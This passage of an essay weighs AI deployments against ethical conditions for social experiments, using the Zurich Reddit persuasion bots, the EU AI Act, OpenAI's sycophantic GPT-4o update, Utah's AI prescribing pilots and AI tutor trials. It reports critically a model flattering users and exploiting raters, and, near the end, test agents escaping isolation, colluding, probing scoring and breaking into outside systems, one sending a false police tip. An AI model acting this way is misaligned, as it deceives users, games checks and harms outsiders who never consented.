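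A study by researchers at the University of Zurich shows both the value and the weakness of academic review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly used AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots posted more than a thousand comments and took on invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The users' lack of consent was among the main criticisms in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

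A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, a university spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university had already given the principal investigator a formal warning by the time the study became public in April 2025, though The Decoder reports that the university considered the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

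Mollen says academic review differs from corporate self-regulation because outsiders impose it, researchers must undergo it, and it can decide whether a study goes ahead. The university said the Zurich committee lacked that last power. The contrast between universities and companies is therefore less sharp than Mollen suggests, but it is still real, because a committee had examined the plan and the forum's members had an institution they could complain to. A company testing persuasive bots on its own users would often have needed no such review, and the users might never have found out.

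### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, closes part of this gap. It largely exempts research and testing before a product's release but has separate rules for tests in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Those rules cover private companies, but only when they test "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or policing.

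Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions must submit a testing plan to a national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The company must also register the test, although tests for policing and border control go into a part of the European database that the public cannot see. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, for up to six more.

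Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires a person's freely given, informed consent before they take part in a test of an AI system. People may refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The company must also tell them how to ask for the reversal of a decision the system has made about them. The Act makes an exception to consent for law enforcement when asking for it would prevent the test.

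The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, extended the testing rules to more products and postponed other parts of the Act. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Rules | Systems covered | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world testing (Articles 60 and 61) | High-risk uses listed in Annex III and, since the amendment, products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Since 2 August 2026 |
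| National testing schemes (Article 60a) | Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery | Now, in countries that choose to adopt a scheme |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems | Annex III uses; products under Annex I | From 2 December 2027; from 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | High-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |

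The national schemes must include consent and withdrawal, but the amendment does not carry over the duty to register tests in the European database. Consent will also be hard to apply on a public road, because a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car cannot agree to a test the way its passenger can. In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) argues that researchers often cannot respect consent and withdrawal in real-world settings without severely altering the research. The Act avoids some of this difficulty by defining a subject as someone who "participates" in a test, but that may leave out bystanders who bear some of the risk. They have to rely on the authority that approves the plan.

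Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to Martin and Schinzinger's duty to monitor. It requires companies to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still complies with the Act, which is narrower than looking for effects on society. The duty also has little force for now. The Act exempts high-risk systems released before its main requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. To explain the amendments to the Act, the European Union cited delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

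None of these rules covers the release of a chatbot for general use, which falls under separate provisions of the Act, and a bot that argues on a discussion forum would not ordinarily count as high-risk. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so until then a company can sell hiring software without meeting them, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. Yet a company that first wants to test the software on real applicants must get its plan approved and ask each applicant for consent.

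## How do actual AI deployments measure up to the conditions?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already defends its releases as a way of learning from use. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this "iterative deployment". The company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump, so it treated early models with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can best make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It also argues that releasing each system gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

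Much of this fits van de Poel's sixteen conditions. OpenAI tests models before and after release, expects social benefits, and says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or restricted settings. Having time to adapt could also make society more resilient. But the post does not mention a right to withdraw, extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair division of risks, or compensation for harm. On democratic approval, OpenAI says societies will have to decide some trade-offs democratically, and it invites public comment on its written rules for how its models should behave, but neither gives anyone outside the company the power to refuse a release.

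Van de Poel wants the number of people exposed to a technology to grow gradually, while OpenAI mainly describes gradual growth in what its models can do. A model only slightly more capable than the last can still reach hundreds of millions of people within days, exposing them all to any new fault at once.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI accepts that risks may become unacceptable even relative to the benefits, but it does not say how strong the evidence must be. Brundage's worry is serious because a company that held back only when it had such evidence could justify almost any first release.

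OpenAI came closer to van de Poel's approach in 2026, with a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. The company says this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but it is better evidence for starting small, since the failures were found before the public had the model.

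### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

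Before launching the update, OpenAI ran standard tests of ability and behaviour, checked for dangerous answers, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The standard tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response.

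The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in its raters, so that its answers look better without being better. A trial that mainly measures whether people like the answers is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy.

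By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the release began. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

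OpenAI did well on monitoring and on being able to stop. It did much worse on the condition that developers first use other reasonable ways of learning about risks. It could have tested for flattery without involving hundreds of millions of people, and it began adding such tests to its process after reversing the update. It also failed to inform users about the update, so they could hardly choose to avoid it. The A/B test was a sensible small step, but OpenAI went straight from that test to releasing the update to everyone.

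OpenAI said it had not fully recognised that many users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it had little chance of giving extra protection to those who most needed it. Restoring the old model also could not undo what people had already done on bad advice.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases it also planned to let users opt in to an early trial. That would come closer to informed consent if OpenAI told the volunteers what might go wrong.

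### Prescribing by AI in Utah

Utah sets terms before a company begins a pilot. In 2024, the Legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In the autumn of 2026, under such an agreement, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments.

The pilot is open to adults who sign up. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that it covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne, and limits the system to treatments approved in advance. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The system then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. This stage ends at the 500th patient, according to *Utah approves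 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Disclosure rules give patients some protection beyond the choice to sign up. Utah law requires disclosure when a person deals with AI in a regulated occupation, and each agreement must specify what the company has to tell consumers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients in the prescribing pilots can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. A company that misses a safety benchmark cannot advance to lighter supervision. The state audits the companies, requires monthly reports from them, and can end a pilot at any time for any reason.

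The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The office requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

As written, these rules meet many of van de Poel's conditions, including those on gradual expansion, responsibility, withdrawal and compensation. Acne is also a good place to start, since a wrong cream is usually easier to correct than a wrong heart drug. The approval has a democratic basis, because elected legislators created the office and set the limits of its power.

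That approval was contentious for an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In a letter to the office in April 2026, the state's medical board complained that it had not been consulted and called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The office refused, saying Doctronic was operating safely and physicians were overseeing the current phase, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A working group of the board now reviews proposals before approval.

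The office has since tightened Doctronic's terms. At first, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250. The office also removed two drugs from the list. These changes are good evidence that the office is willing to adapt an experiment. But the same office approved the pilot and decided whether to suspend it, so patients depend heavily on its willingness to admit a mistake.

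Before Nolla's pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that staged designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. Early success may also be weak evidence of safety. If a treatment caused serious harm to one patient in a thousand, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of no cases among the first 500 patients. The state would then reduce its checks while it still knew little about rare harms.

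In November 2026, the office published a draft law on clinical AI. It defines meaningful review as a clinician's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient (quoted in Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The reviews in the later stages of Nolla's pilot would come too late to meet that definition. The office describes the draft as open to change, which is appropriate because Nolla's pilot had been running for only a couple of months and is due to end in October 2027.

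How federal law applies is also uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. The Utah office agrees that its pilots do not override federal law.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. That is reassuring about obvious errors, but it does not show whether patients fare better or worse than they would have with an ordinary appointment. Finding out would require comparing these patients' outcomes with those of similar patients who saw a doctor.

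### What a comparison group shows about AI tutors

Researchers have made comparisons of this kind in education, and Van de Poel has helped adapt his conditions to that field. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025), which he wrote with Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, groups the conditions into four procedures and makes them stricter as AI takes over more of a teacher's work. On its six-level scale, the teacher has full control at level 2, where AI offers supportive information, and the AI controls every task at level 6.

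| Procedure | What it involves | How automation changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual testing | Trials of a prototype, then a field experiment, then another with a representative sample | Recommended at levels 2 and 3; required from level 4 |
| Detection of risks and side effects | Protecting data, looking for side effects and making problems easy to report | From level 4, researchers must actively ask about problems, with additional consent |
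| Explainability and severity | Registering in advance why the tool should work, how to test this and when to stop | Applies from level 2 upwards |
| Democratic oversight | An ethics committee and an advisory council of students and professionals | From level 3, either body can refer a case to a public committee; at level 6 referral is compulsory |

Dekker and colleagues have not yet tested these procedures in practice, and the public committee would have to be created. Like Mollen, they want companies held to the same standards as universities. They point out that some companies run large field experiments every day, whose results seldom become public. Their most useful addition is to require causal evidence. Van de Poel's original conditions require monitoring, but a school can monitor an AI tutor closely and still not know whether it helped.

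*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., October 2026) reports a randomised trial across 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

After an ordinary release, the university might never have noticed. If grades fell, staff could blame a harder exam or a weaker year group. If the strongest students used the tutor most, their good results might make the tutor look successful. Comparing sections with and without access makes such explanations much less likely, because the sections are otherwise similar.

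Another trial found a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes where instructors had designed their own uses of AI with control classes, taking past results into account. Learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the testing was by supervised pen-and-paper exam, so students could not have AI produce the answers.

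The two trials differed in their tools, settings and measures, so neither result refutes the other. They suggest that "AI tutoring" is too broad a category to approve or reject. A university that buys an AI tutor cannot safely rely on a good result from a different one, and it may need a new trial if the product or the way teachers use it changes.

A comparison group also helps only if researchers measure the right thing. OpenAI compared two groups of users before releasing its flattering update, but learned mainly which answers people preferred. If Liu and colleagues had asked only whether students liked the tutor, they could have missed the fall in grades.

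Such a trial still harms the students in it, and somebody should consider how to make up for their lower grades. But it limits the harm to some sections of a course. Releasing the same tutor to every student could have done the same harm to more of them, without the comparison that revealed it.

### When tests reached outsiders

Van de Poel's first condition encourages developers to learn what they can about a technology before exposing the public to it. In 2026, some of this preliminary testing affected outsiders. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

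METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no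 attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

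The people who ran these websites and systems were neither customers nor trial participants. They had no chance to consent or withdraw, and could protect themselves only if they noticed the problem or somebody told them, so prompt notice matters even more for them than for customers. OpenAI spotted its flattering update within a few days, while it was watching the reactions of a very large number of users, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report a single false tip. That delay suggests that nobody was watching closely enough for effects outside the test.

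Containment also failed, which weakens the usual reason for leaving laboratory tests to developers. The bargain that Krohn and Weyer described does not cover a test that reaches a police department. The EU AI Act's broad exemption for testing before release also doesn't fit such cases well. Anthropic sensibly responded by cutting off live internet access, but only after outsiders had borne the risk.

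On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). In van de Poel's terms, the state is alleging a lack of due care rather than ignorance. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that hundreds of agents would act together, but a company testing whether AI can break into computers has an obvious reason to make sure the AI cannot reach other people's computers.
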